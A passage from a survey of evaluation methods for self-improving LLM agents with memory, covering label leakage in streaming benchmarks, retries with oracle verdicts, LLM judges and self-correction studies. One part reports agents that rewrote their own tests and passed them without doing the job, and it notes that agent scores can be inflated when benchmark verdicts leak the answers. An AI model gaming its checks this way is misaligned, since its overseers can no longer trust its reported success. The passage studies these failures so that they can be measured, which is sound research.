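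Their system, MatRecall, stores every episode, right or wrong, with the query, the evidence it consulted, the prediction, the true outcome, the error and a short lesson. It can also search a fixed library of training examples. All the LLM methods used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Four of the 22 tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Measure | No memory | Fixed library | MatRecall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
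| Synthesis steps | overlap, higher is better | 0.442 | 0.826 | 0.910 |
| Length of a laser melt pool | error in µm | 671.6 | 277.6 | 91.7 |
| Magnetic moment | error | 1.771 | 0.689 | 0.525 |
| Bulk modulus (stiffness) | error in GPa | 42.0 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

The main result is a median improvement of 61.7% over the model without memory. Most of that improvement comes from the library, which contains only training answers and would also be acceptable under the first view. The fairest comparison is with a version that has the same library and can decide when to search it, but keeps no record of its own predictions. The median improvement over that version was 10.0%.

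The benefit was much larger when the memory already held a similar case. The improvement over the same version was about 4% for the first case from a given material or process group, and about 20% once the memory held at least one case from that group. As with ReMem's larger gains on similar tasks, we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the improvement came from lessons or stored answers.

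In a separate set of runs on 654 cases, Zhang and Tsuda changed one part of the memory at a time. The figures show how much better the full MatRecall did than each variant, as a median across tasks:

| Variant | MatRecall's advantage |
|---|---|
| Verified cases without the agent's actions and evidence | +0.4% |
| Score only, without the true outcome | +4.8% |
| Delayed writing of memory | −0.1% |

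Revealing the full answer helped, but not by much. This doesn't show that telling the model only whether it was right or wrong would work almost as well, because a numerical score reveals far more. If the model predicts 900 °C and learns that it was off by 50 degrees, the answer is either 850 or 950 °C. Writing memory later made no measurable difference, at least in streams of 32 cases or fewer.

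Zhang and Tsuda also stopped the feedback, froze the memories and tested them on 429 new cases from groups that weren't in the streams. MatRecall beat the fixed library on nine of 14 tasks. Such a test is a useful addition to any labelled stream because it measures how well the finished memory works. The evidence for any single task is still weak because some streams had only 10 to 22 cases, all the results come from one model, and the study reports no significance tests.

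### What makes the score valid

A running score from a labelled stream means what it should only under these conditions, which apply equally to labelled online runs of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet:

1. Each task has one scored attempt.
2. The benchmark records that attempt before the answer or verdict reaches the agent or its memory.
3. The stream never returns to a task whose answer it has revealed.
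4. Every run starts with a fresh memory.
5. The researcher reports the order of the tasks.

The third condition is the easiest to break without noticing, because a second pass can fully satisfy the second condition. Suppose an airline agent that knows nothing about the cancellation policy faces three yes/no questions about whether the policy allows a cancellation, and always says yes. It learns only whether each answer was right, and it stores those results.

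| Task | Correct answer | First pass | Verdict stored | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking 12 | no | yes | incorrect | no |
| Booking 17 | yes | yes | correct | yes |
| Booking 31 | no | yes | incorrect | no |
| **Score** | | **1 of 3** | | **3 of 3** |

In both passes, the agent commits to each answer before it sees the verdict. But by the second pass, its memory already contains the verdict from the first, and for a yes/no question, "incorrect" reveals the correct answer. The agent has learned nothing about fares, and it will still say yes to booking 44. With 49 possible diagnoses, verdicts would reveal the correct answers more slowly, but showing the agent the full answers would reveal them all after one pass.

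The fourth condition matters because reusing a memory from an earlier run on the same tasks amounts to a second pass over them. A researcher who repeats a stream with five random seeds has to empty the memory before each run. Sharing a memory between agents can also break the rule if several agents answer the same task, because a later agent could read an earlier one's confirmed answer. In one StreamBench method, three different models share their verified answers, which raised the DDXPlus score to 83.50%. This is legitimate because the models take turns, so only one diagnoses each patient.

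Order matters because early tasks determine what the agent knows when it reaches later ones. Wu and colleagues shuffled their streams five times and found that the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same. Zhang and Tsuda used five shuffled orders and five that kept related materials together. The median gain over the library version ranged from 6.9% to 11.2% in the shuffled orders and from 4.0% to 13.7% in the grouped ones. Sorting by difficulty can have a larger effect. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, the simple retrieval method averaged 57% when easy tasks came first and 69% when hard tasks did. A single unexplained order could therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

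### When verdicts are rare or late

All of this assumes that someone supplies the verdicts. StreamBench gives one after every answer, but a customer who got the right booking usually leaves without saying so. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and more varied than theirs. Noise alone need not prevent learning, since one of Monea and colleagues' methods still learned when a tenth of the verdicts were false. Missing verdicts are a bigger concern. *AgentStream* also reveals each task only after the agent has finished the previous one, but it provides no labels.

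The best reply is that in some fields, most clearly forecasting, events eventually reveal the correct answer. In *Live-Evo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 500 questions about real events over ten weeks and updated its memory from the outcomes. Its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, improved by 20.8% over static baselines. The search tool returned only pages from before each question closed, so the agent could not look up the result.

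Live-Evo also retries the questions it forecast worst after the outcome is known, and keeps a draft lesson only if it improves the forecast. Only the original forecast counts toward the score, so these retries don't invalidate it. But they are a weak test of the lesson, since a draft that just stated the outcome would pass.

Such verdicts tend to arrive late. A system that predicts which students will disengage next week, the subject of *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026), has to wait a week to learn whether it was right. Labels are also delayed in fraud detection, and *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes the usual solution of holding cases in a buffer until their labels arrive. By then the system may have learned enough from other cases to give a better answer. The score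 must still use the original prediction, as *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) specifies, because somebody acted on that one.

Delay can also slow learning. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) reports that the running accuracy of image classifiers, tested on data that changed over time, fell steadily as the delay grew. MatRecall's performance did not drop with delay, but its cases came from a fixed collection, so an old outcome was as relevant as a new one. Cases from an airline that changes its fare rules every month would be more like the image classifiers' data.

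A benchmark can imitate delayed and scarce feedback by delaying or withholding some of the labels it uses for scoring. *Active learning for data streams*, a 2023 survey, describes a variant in which the learner predicts first and then decides whether to request the true label, within a limited budget. This procedure would suit an agent that can ask a supervisor for help. If the supervisor instead checks a random tenth of cancellations a day later, the benchmark can release a random tenth of the verdicts after a day's worth of tasks and still score every answer. Real feedback is rarely a random sample. Customers with a wrong booking are more likely to write in, so an agent that stores only confirmed successes, as Self-StreamICL does, might have very little to store.

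## Using only the feedback a deployed agent would see

When nobody at the airline checks the agent's cancellations, its only evidence is the tool messages, the policy document and its own judgement. On the third view, a benchmark agent should write its memory from the same evidence alone. Only the final scorer uses the ground truth, and it counts successes without returning any feedback to the agent.

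The reason for this rule is that a benchmark score is meant to predict how a system will perform in deployment. A reported improvement over 500 tasks implies that an airline installing the same system will see a similar improvement. If the benchmark told the memory writer which attempts were correct, that prediction holds only for an airline where a supervisor checks every conversation and gives the memory writer the same information.

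Benchmark verdicts also remove the hardest part of the problem. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* that verification is the bottleneck in self-improvement. An agent that can't tell whether it succeeded doesn't know when to try again or which of its lessons are misleading. If a benchmark supplies the verdicts, a method that never notices its own mistakes can look as good as one that catches most of them.

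*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) calls a memory loop "label-free" if the ground truth is unavailable when the agent writes its memory. Such an agent still has evidence, including retrieved documents, program output and consistency checks. The question is how well it can use this evidence to decide what to keep.

### A curator without an answer key

Dynamic Cheatsheet, from Suzgun and colleagues, is one of the simplest label-free designs. A single language model plays two roles under different instructions. For question xᵢ and memory Mᵢ:

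1. The generator answers: ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ).
2. The curator rewrites the memory: Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ).

The curator doesn't receive the signal fₜ from the general memory loop here, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution is right. It keeps what looks correct and reusable, and removes entries that a better method has replaced. In a second variant, DC-RS, the software first finds the three most similar past questions and the model's own answers. The curator then revises the memory before the generator answers. The curator can see the current question, as it could in real use, but not the reference answer.

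The best-known result comes from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). The table gives the percentage of 100 puzzles that two older models solved.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 12 |
| Longer instructions, empty memory | 19 | 10 |
| Similar past answers, pasted in unedited | 6 | 11 |
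| Dynamic Cheatsheet, first variant | 93 | 14 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, DC-RS | 99 | 14 |

Early in the run, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination. The curator stored it, and the model reused it on almost every later puzzle. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its memory never contained such a program, and it solved only two more puzzles. The memory could carry a good method over to later tasks only after the model had found one. Claude did find one, in code, for a puzzle about filling in the missing operators in an equation, and DC-RS raised its score there from 44.8% to 97.8%.

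The Game of 24 is also an unusually easy test of self-grading. The curator hardly needed an answer key, because checking a solution takes only arithmetic, and a program that searches for 24 does this automatically. Graduate-level science questions can't be checked this way. On one set of these, DC-RS raised Claude's score from 59.6% to 68.7%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 57.1%. On engineering questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule in memory can spread to similar questions just as a good one can.

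Some of the headline gains also come from longer instructions rather than memory. On 133 problems from a mathematics competition, Claude scored 6.7% with a plain prompt and 40.6% with DC-RS. With DC-RS's longer instructions but an empty memory, it scored 30.1%, so memory accounts for about 10 of the 34 points gained.

### Learning from failures that the agent finds itself

Dynamic Cheatsheet leaves grading to the curator's general judgement. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, make it a separate step, so that the agent can learn from failures as well as successes. Each run starts with an empty memory, and the tasks arrive one at a time:

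1. The software finds the most similar past task and gives the agent the lessons from it.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The same model, now acting as judge, reads the request, the trajectory and the result, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no reference answer.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
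5. The software adds the lessons to memory without removing old ones.

In one example, a shopper asks when she made her first purchase on a website. Without memory, the agent looks only at the "Recent Orders" table and gives the date of the latest order. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the right date.

The table gives the percentage of 684 WebArena tasks that each agent completed. AWM also uses an LLM judge here, but learns only from attempts the judge accepts.

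| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The gains over no memory are convincing for the two Gemini models (about eight and seven points) and less so for Claude (under five). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%.

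Learning from failures seems to help. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with ReasoningBank's lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures gained only six tasks, but AWM's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failed attempts. StreamBench's agents likewise did worse with their incorrect attempts in the prompt. ReasoningBank differs because it stores lessons about mistakes, which don't present the mistakes as examples to copy.

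The judge agreed with the ground truth on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To test how much this matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges of known accuracy. Performance was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and best at 100%. However, the simulated judges made their mistakes at random, and scattered errors may do little harm to a memory. A real judge may repeatedly accept the same kind of mistake, which could fill the memory with advice to keep making it.

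A label-free run can also depend on ground truth if benchmark scores were used to choose its settings. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from one past task by default. On the shopping tasks, this setting scored 49.7%, compared with 46.0% for two past tasks and 44.4% for four. If a comparison like this guided the choice, the design relied on benchmark answers even though none were used to write the memory, so label-free methods need validation tasks too.

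### Keeping the official score out of memory

A label-free comparison needs rules for the order of events and for who supplies the verdicts. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeave*, set out a particularly clear protocol in October 2026. EvoWeave stores experience as a graph of small operations, such as finding a contact or sending a message, which the agent can recombine. It shares the following rules with every memory method in the comparison:

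- Each run starts with an empty memory and uses no training data.
- The agent takes the test tasks in the order in which the benchmark released them, and never attempts a task twice.
- Memory may contain what the agent observed, such as replies from apps and error messages, together with an LLM judge's verdict on the attempt.
- All methods that need a verdict get it from the same judge with the same prompt.
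- The official evaluator runs only after an attempt has ended. Its score goes into the results table and never into memory.

The rule against second attempts keeps a method from gaining an unfair advantage by going over the tasks again. Because all the methods use the same judge, none can win by having better verdicts, but any mistake the judge makes consistently can get into every method's memory.

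The tests included AppWorld, in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps for things like email, music and payments. Averaged over three models, EvoWeave completed 51.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set, compared with 44.9% without memory. On the harder set, it completed 28.0%, compared with 23.0% without memory. Its lead over ReasoningBank was about two points on each set. Standard deviations for the individual models were between two and five points, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that any difference is statistically significant.

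These rules restrict the feedback an agent can use, but they don't exclude near-identical tasks, such as WebArena tasks built from the same template. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a separate test with frozen memory to measure only transfer.

### Judges that the agent writes before it starts

A judge prompt usually comes from researchers who know the benchmark, and an airline would have to write its own. SelfSuite, which Asgari and colleagues at Microsoft presented in September 2026, has the agent's own model write the judges. It works as follows:

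1. Before deployment, the model reads the policy, the tool descriptions and three sample tasks without answers. It writes one to three judges, each of which checks one thing, such as whether the agent followed the policy. Some judges can veto an attempt on their own, while others add to a score that has to reach a threshold.
2. The researchers freeze this set of judges, which they call a suite.
3. After each attempt, software looks up the relevant records, so the judges can see the resulting state as well as the conversation.
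4. If the suite rejects the attempt, the agent tries once more with feedback. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or gets a clearly higher score from the judges.
5. The model writes lessons, and the memory records how often each lesson came before a success or a failure.

In the airline example, the records show that booking 12 was on the cheapest fare, so a judge that compares the records with the policy can reject the attempt despite the tool's confirmation. Freezing the suite of judges prevents the agent from gradually lowering its own standards. A variant that kept revising its judges during the run did no better.

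Real deployments often have some expert help at the start, so Asgari and colleagues label every result with one of three regimes. A "world" is an environment the agent works in, such as the airline.

| Regime | Ground truth that the method may use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No ground truth | None, whether for learning or for deciding what to do next | Deployable |
| Expert-onboarded | Verdicts on exactly ten tasks per world, once, before deployment; these tasks never count towards the score | Deployable |
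| Oracle ceiling | The verdict on every task | Upper bound only |

The first regime requires more than hiding the answer from the prompt. ACE's released code has a setting that hides the answer but still lets correctness affect what the program does next, so Asgari and colleagues changed the code to remove that effect.

In the tests, SelfSuite could use the ten expert verdicts to adjust which judges count and how strict the suite is, but only if the change improved agreement with the expert on labelled tasks that were not used to choose it. ACE used the verdicts to help write lessons before deployment, which gave the agent a warm start. Both systems then continued without labels.

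### Which differences are larger than the noise

The main experiment used GPT-5.5 and had five repeats, each with 50 new tasks, half from AppWorld and half from tau2-bench. Tau2-bench is the successor to τ-bench and covers an airline, a shop and a telecom company. All methods were run on the same tasks. The table gives mean success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across repeats for the overall score.

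| Method | Expert verdicts per world | tau2-bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 0 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 ± 6.2 |
| ACE, cold start | 0 | 71.2 | 91.2 | 81.2 ± 3.6 |
| ACE, warm start | 10 | 77.6 | 90.4 | 84.0 ± 3.2 |
| SelfSuite, new suite | 0 | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.4 ± 3.9 |
| SelfSuite, calibrated suite | 10 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 84.4 ± 4.6 |

Because the tasks were the same, Asgari and colleagues could compare methods within each repeat, which removes some of the noise. If a 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference between the methods.

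| Comparison | Overall difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated SelfSuite − no memory | +8.0 | 2.2 to 13.8 |
| Warm ACE − no memory | +7.6 | 2.2 to 13.0 |
| New SelfSuite − no memory | +6.0 | −0.3 to 12.3 |
| Cold ACE − no memory | +4.8 | −5.8 to 15.4 |
| Warm ACE − cold ACE | +2.8 | −4.6 to 10.2 |
| Calibrated SelfSuite − new SelfSuite | +2.0 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Calibrated SelfSuite − warm ACE | +0.4 | −2.8 to 3.6 |

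Only the two methods with expert verdicts clearly beat the agent without memory. Calibrated SelfSuite leads warm ACE by one task out of 250, so the two are effectively tied. ACE's improvement from 81.2% to 84.0% is in the expected direction but also within the noise.

Calibration raised SelfSuite's score by two points, or five tasks out of 250. The gain is slightly larger than the noise, but the expert's verdicts probably explain little of it. They changed the judges only in the shop world, which belongs to tau2-bench, yet the gain was 0.8 points on tau2-bench and 3.2 on AppWorld, where calibration did not change the judges. The uncalibrated version wrote new judges for each repeat, so the difference may come from which judges the model happened to write.

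A second experiment, also with five repeats, gives better evidence for the version without labels. SelfSuite scored 89.5%, compared with 85.0% for ACE without labels, a difference of 4.6 points after rounding (interval 1.7 to 7.4). Against the agent without memory, the difference was 7.8 points (0.6 to 15.1). But SelfSuite also has a second attempt at each task. Removing that attempt lowered the score by 7.8 points (3.5 to 12.1), as much as SelfSuite's advantage over the plain agent. Removing the memory lowered the score by 6.4 points on average but raised it in two of the five repeats. These results support using self-written judges to decide when to retry, but provide much less evidence about how well such judges guide memory.

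The judges' strictness may be one reason. In a single run on the airline tasks, a newly written suite accepted 6% of the results, while the true success rate was about 66%. Such strictness does little harm when a rejection only leads to another attempt, but a memory would record the lessons used in wrongly rejected attempts as having led to failures.

The second attempt is also less realistic than the feedback that triggers it, because a benchmark can run each attempt on a fresh copy of the database and submit the better one. At a real airline, the agent would already have cancelled booking 12 by the time the judges reject the first attempt. An airline shouldn't expect the full gain unless the agent can rehearse its actions or undo them.

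### What the environment reveals

ACE's results show how much a label-free method depends on its environment. Without expert verdicts, ACE scored 12.8 points above the agent without memory on AppWorld and 3.2 points below it on tau2-bench. In AppWorld the agent writes code and can see much of its success by running it. A wrong call produces an error, and a correct one returns data the agent can inspect. Compliance with a policy produces no such feedback, which is why the tool's message about booking 12 looked like success.

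SelfSuite's second attempt follows the same pattern. Removing it lowered the score by 14.9 points on tau2-bench but by only 3.2 and 1.4 points on AppWorld's two test sets, so the judges helped most where the environment gave the least information.

Other environments fall between these two. The middle column below follows *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, which lists signals that need no reference answer. The last column adds a mistake those signals could miss.

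| Agent's work | Warning signs without the answer | A mistake that may leave no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | The query fails, times out or returns nothing | A valid query that counts orders instead of customers |
| Programming | The code doesn't compile, crashes or breaks a stated property | A program that runs but rounds prices the wrong way |
| Research | A citation doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, or sources disagree | Several sources that repeat one error |
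| Tool use | The call is malformed, or repeating it changes the result | A well-formed call that breaks company policy |

A label-free result on AppWorld is weak evidence that the same method will work for an airline. Both experiments use only the feedback a deployed agent would see, but that feedback reveals most of the agent's mistakes on AppWorld and not in airline tasks. Tests of self-grading are therefore most informative in environments like tau2-bench.

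### When users, tests or experts do give verdicts

Critics can object that the rule is too strict. Users complain, programmers run tests, and companies pay experts to check work, so barring an agent from learning from any of this makes it less realistic.

This is a good objection to a ban on all verdicts, but the third view doesn't require such a ban. Under that view, whether a verdict may be used depends on whether the agent would get the same signal in deployment, in the same form, as often and as soon, which is a factual question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI, points out that relying on repeated human judgements limits how far an agent can improve.

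*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a benchmark for cases where users do respond. It has two streams, one of 2,000 office tasks and one of 1,800 AI research tasks. The agent gets one live attempt at each task, and a simulated user then responds once with a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. The user has the grading criteria, but the agent never sees them or the reference answers. The main measure is the average gain over a frozen copy of the agent on the same stream.

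DEAL also handles extra attempts more realistically than a retry that replaces the first result. In Tan and colleagues' training method, the agent can practise on saved copies of a finished task, but the user keeps the original result and gives no further feedback. The method changes the model's weights, though the same arrangement would suit memory. The least realistic part is the user, who grades every task against a detailed list of criteria. Tan and colleagues call this feedback an "idealized simplification".

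A deployed coding agent can see a programmer's existing tests, so it may learn from them. But a benchmark's hidden tests often check the change the agent has to make, and a real project may have no such tests when someone reports the problem. Even available tests can mislead. *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that their value depends on what they cover and whether the reference they use is correct.

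An agent can write its own tests, but it may pass them without doing the job. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite both a program that plays Atari games and the tests for that program. With GPT-5.5, the final program got a perfect score on its own tests but lost every point at Pong.

Their remedy was a small outside check that compared each new version with the old one on hidden games and returned only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. In the game Breakout, this raised the average score for all six models tested, for example from 7.4 to 15.2 with GPT-5.5, although results varied widely between runs. The hidden games were separate from the final evaluation, whose scores never influenced which version the system kept.

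An airline could do the same by replaying a few closed cases whose correct outcomes it knows before deploying a new version of the memory. In a benchmark, validation tasks can serve this purpose.

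## Using the answer to the task being scored: retries and upper bounds

The first three views keep the ground truth for a scored task from the agent until its answer is fixed. The fourth drops this restriction. Suppose the airline agent cancels booking 12, the benchmark's script returns 0, and the harness restores the database and restarts the agent with a note that its first attempt failed. The customer has only two bookings, so the agent cancels booking 17 and passes without ever having checked a fare or seen the reference answer.

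Retrying a task after an attempt scores 0 is a control-flow use of labels, in which ground truth decides whether the agent retries, stops or stores something, even though the model never reads it. It is also leakage, because the 0 carries information about the answer and the benchmark scores the next attempt. Researchers can defend this by arguing that the agent's users will have a checker that gives the same verdicts, so the benchmark measures search with a verifier. They can also defend it by reporting the result only as an upper bound, or oracle ceiling.

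### What retries achieve with nothing learned

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 40% of independent tries at any task. It gets at most three tries, and an oracle, meaning a check against the ground truth, stops it at its first success.

| Try | Tasks solved on this try | Total solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.6 × 40% = 24% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 40% = 14.4% | 78.4% |

In general, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of a single try. The agent is no better on its third try than on its first. If it had to submit one of three attempts without knowing which was right, it would still score 40% on average.

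Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the gain from retries smaller. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half also averages 40%, but three tries raise its success rate only to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 49.6%. Working out how much of a reported gain comes from retries therefore requires running plain retries, because the average success rate isn't enough to calculate it.

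Programming benchmarks have a standard name for this quantity. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct sample. With 200 samples, 80 of them correct, pass@3 comes to 78.6%. Chen and colleagues warn that putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives a biased estimate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the pass@k formula assumes each sample is an independent draw from the model. An agent's tries aren't independent if it reads notes on its earlier failures, so its success within k tries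 has to be measured directly.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, a method that requires no tests.

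### Reflexion

Reflexion is the best-known agent built around retries. As Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe it, the loop has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The agent tries the same task again with its latest reflections in the prompt, usually between one and three of them.

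In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, lost track of the lamp and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. The reflection contains both a lesson about the order of steps and a stored answer, since the reset puts the lamp back on desk 1.

The evaluator differs between the paper's experiments, and so does its use of ground truth.

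| Tasks | What decides whether to retry | Source of the verdict | Result without and with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | The game signals completion; a fixed rule or an LLM detects that the agent is stuck | Environment and self-grading | 22 points higher with Reflexion, which solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions (GPT-4 with search) | An exact match with the reference answer | The benchmark's answer | 39% and 51% |
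| HumanEval, Python (GPT-4) | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | Self-grading by running code | 80% and 91% |

In ALFWorld, the fixed rule ends an attempt after more than 30 actions, or when the same action keeps producing the same response. A deployed agent could apply that rule too, but it couldn't reset a real kitchen before trying again. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues say that the agent corrected itself without access to the ground-truth answer. The agent's prompt didn't include the answer, but the experiment used it to select which questions the agent could retry, so the agent never revised a correct answer.

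The HumanEval result is different because Reflexion ran only one final program on the hidden tests. Shinn and colleagues write that earlier systems which debugged against ground-truth tests "invalidate pass@1 eligibility", meaning that they can't report their results as single-attempt scores. Reflexion debugs against tests it writes itself, but these sometimes pass wrong programs. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored 77.1% against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

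The HotpotQA experiment is good evidence that the reflections helped, because the agents without them also retried their failed questions and solved none. Later comparisons are less favourable to Reflexion. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave several methods the same budget and let each retry whatever it had not solved. Plain step-by-step prompting was more cost-efficient than Reflexion on all their benchmarks, although they expect Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget. They also concede that retrying is unsuitable for tasks like HotpotQA, where the answer is hidden and nothing can verify an attempt while the agent is working.

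### Huang et al. remove the labels

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) measured how much such results depended on the labels. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct label. In the other, the model went through both rounds with no label. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (five-option multiple choice) and HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

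| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, label stops the loop | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no label | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, label stops the loop | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, no label | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Without labels, accuracy fell in every case where it had risen with them. The models could now change correct answers to wrong ones, which the labels had prevented, and on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 did this more often than it corrected a wrong answer.

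For CommonSenseQA, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the options not yet tried, and still used the label to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 starts with 24.2% of its answers wrong. A guess among the four remaining options fixes a quarter of these, which adds 6.05 points, as does a second round. This brings accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that the model reached by reviewing its own work. For GPT-4, guessing reached 91.0%, more than five points above self-correction. Four rounds of guessing get every question right because they cover all the remaining options.

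### What has changed since

Those models are now several generations old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment without labels on newer models and found gains on every benchmark, on average across models. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

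Training explains some of the difference between older and newer models. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 models without special reasoning training the same mistakes, once in the user's message and once in the model's own reply. On average, their success rate was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. The data used to train such models contains almost no examples of a writer reconsidering what they wrote, while data generated by reasoning models contains many. A reasoning model may therefore correct itself during its first attempt, leaving fewer mistakes for a second attempt to fix.

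Some measured gains come from finishing an answer rather than correcting it. If a first answer runs out of space before its final line, the grader marks it wrong, and a second answer that finishes counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer in models from 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Where unreadable answers were common, they accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes did. In a smaller check on two much larger models, real changes had no net effect, though the score rose by as much as 27.5 points.

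The finding about ability is therefore out of date, at least for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, but the finding about labels still holds because it doesn't depend on how good the model is. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) showed how much of the gain from retrying can come from a reliable verdict. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 tries per problem when retries were allowed. The table gives the percentage solved.

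| | One try | GPT-4 checks itself | Reliable checker explains the first error | Reliable checker, same prompt each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Block stacking | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Block stacking, disguised wording | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and had no record of earlier attempts, yet it still achieved most of the improvement in the Game of 24 and all of it in graph colouring. Explanations added some improvement in the Game of 24 and in ordinary block stacking, so feedback has some value. But without the last column, a reader would have attributed far too much of the improvement to feedback.

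### When the verifier is part of the job

Search with a verifier is still legitimate. A mathematician with a proof checker doesn't care how many drafts the checker rejected before accepting one. A programmer who submits a failing test with a bug report wants code that passes the test. For this reason, Huang and colleagues accept unit tests as a verifier, but they ask why anyone who already has the answer to a mathematics question would need the model.

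GEPA, which served earlier as a baseline that trains on one set of tasks and is tested on another, also has a mode for this kind of work. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used it to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. In this search mode, the kernels to be written fill both the training set and the validation set, so that GEPA can, in the paper's own word, "overfit" them:

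1. An agent writes a kernel with the current prompt, and the tools return compiler errors or measurements of its performance.
2. A language model reads these results, along with passages from technical manuals that match the errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA keeps prompts that achieve the best result so far on at least one kernel, and builds the next ones from them.

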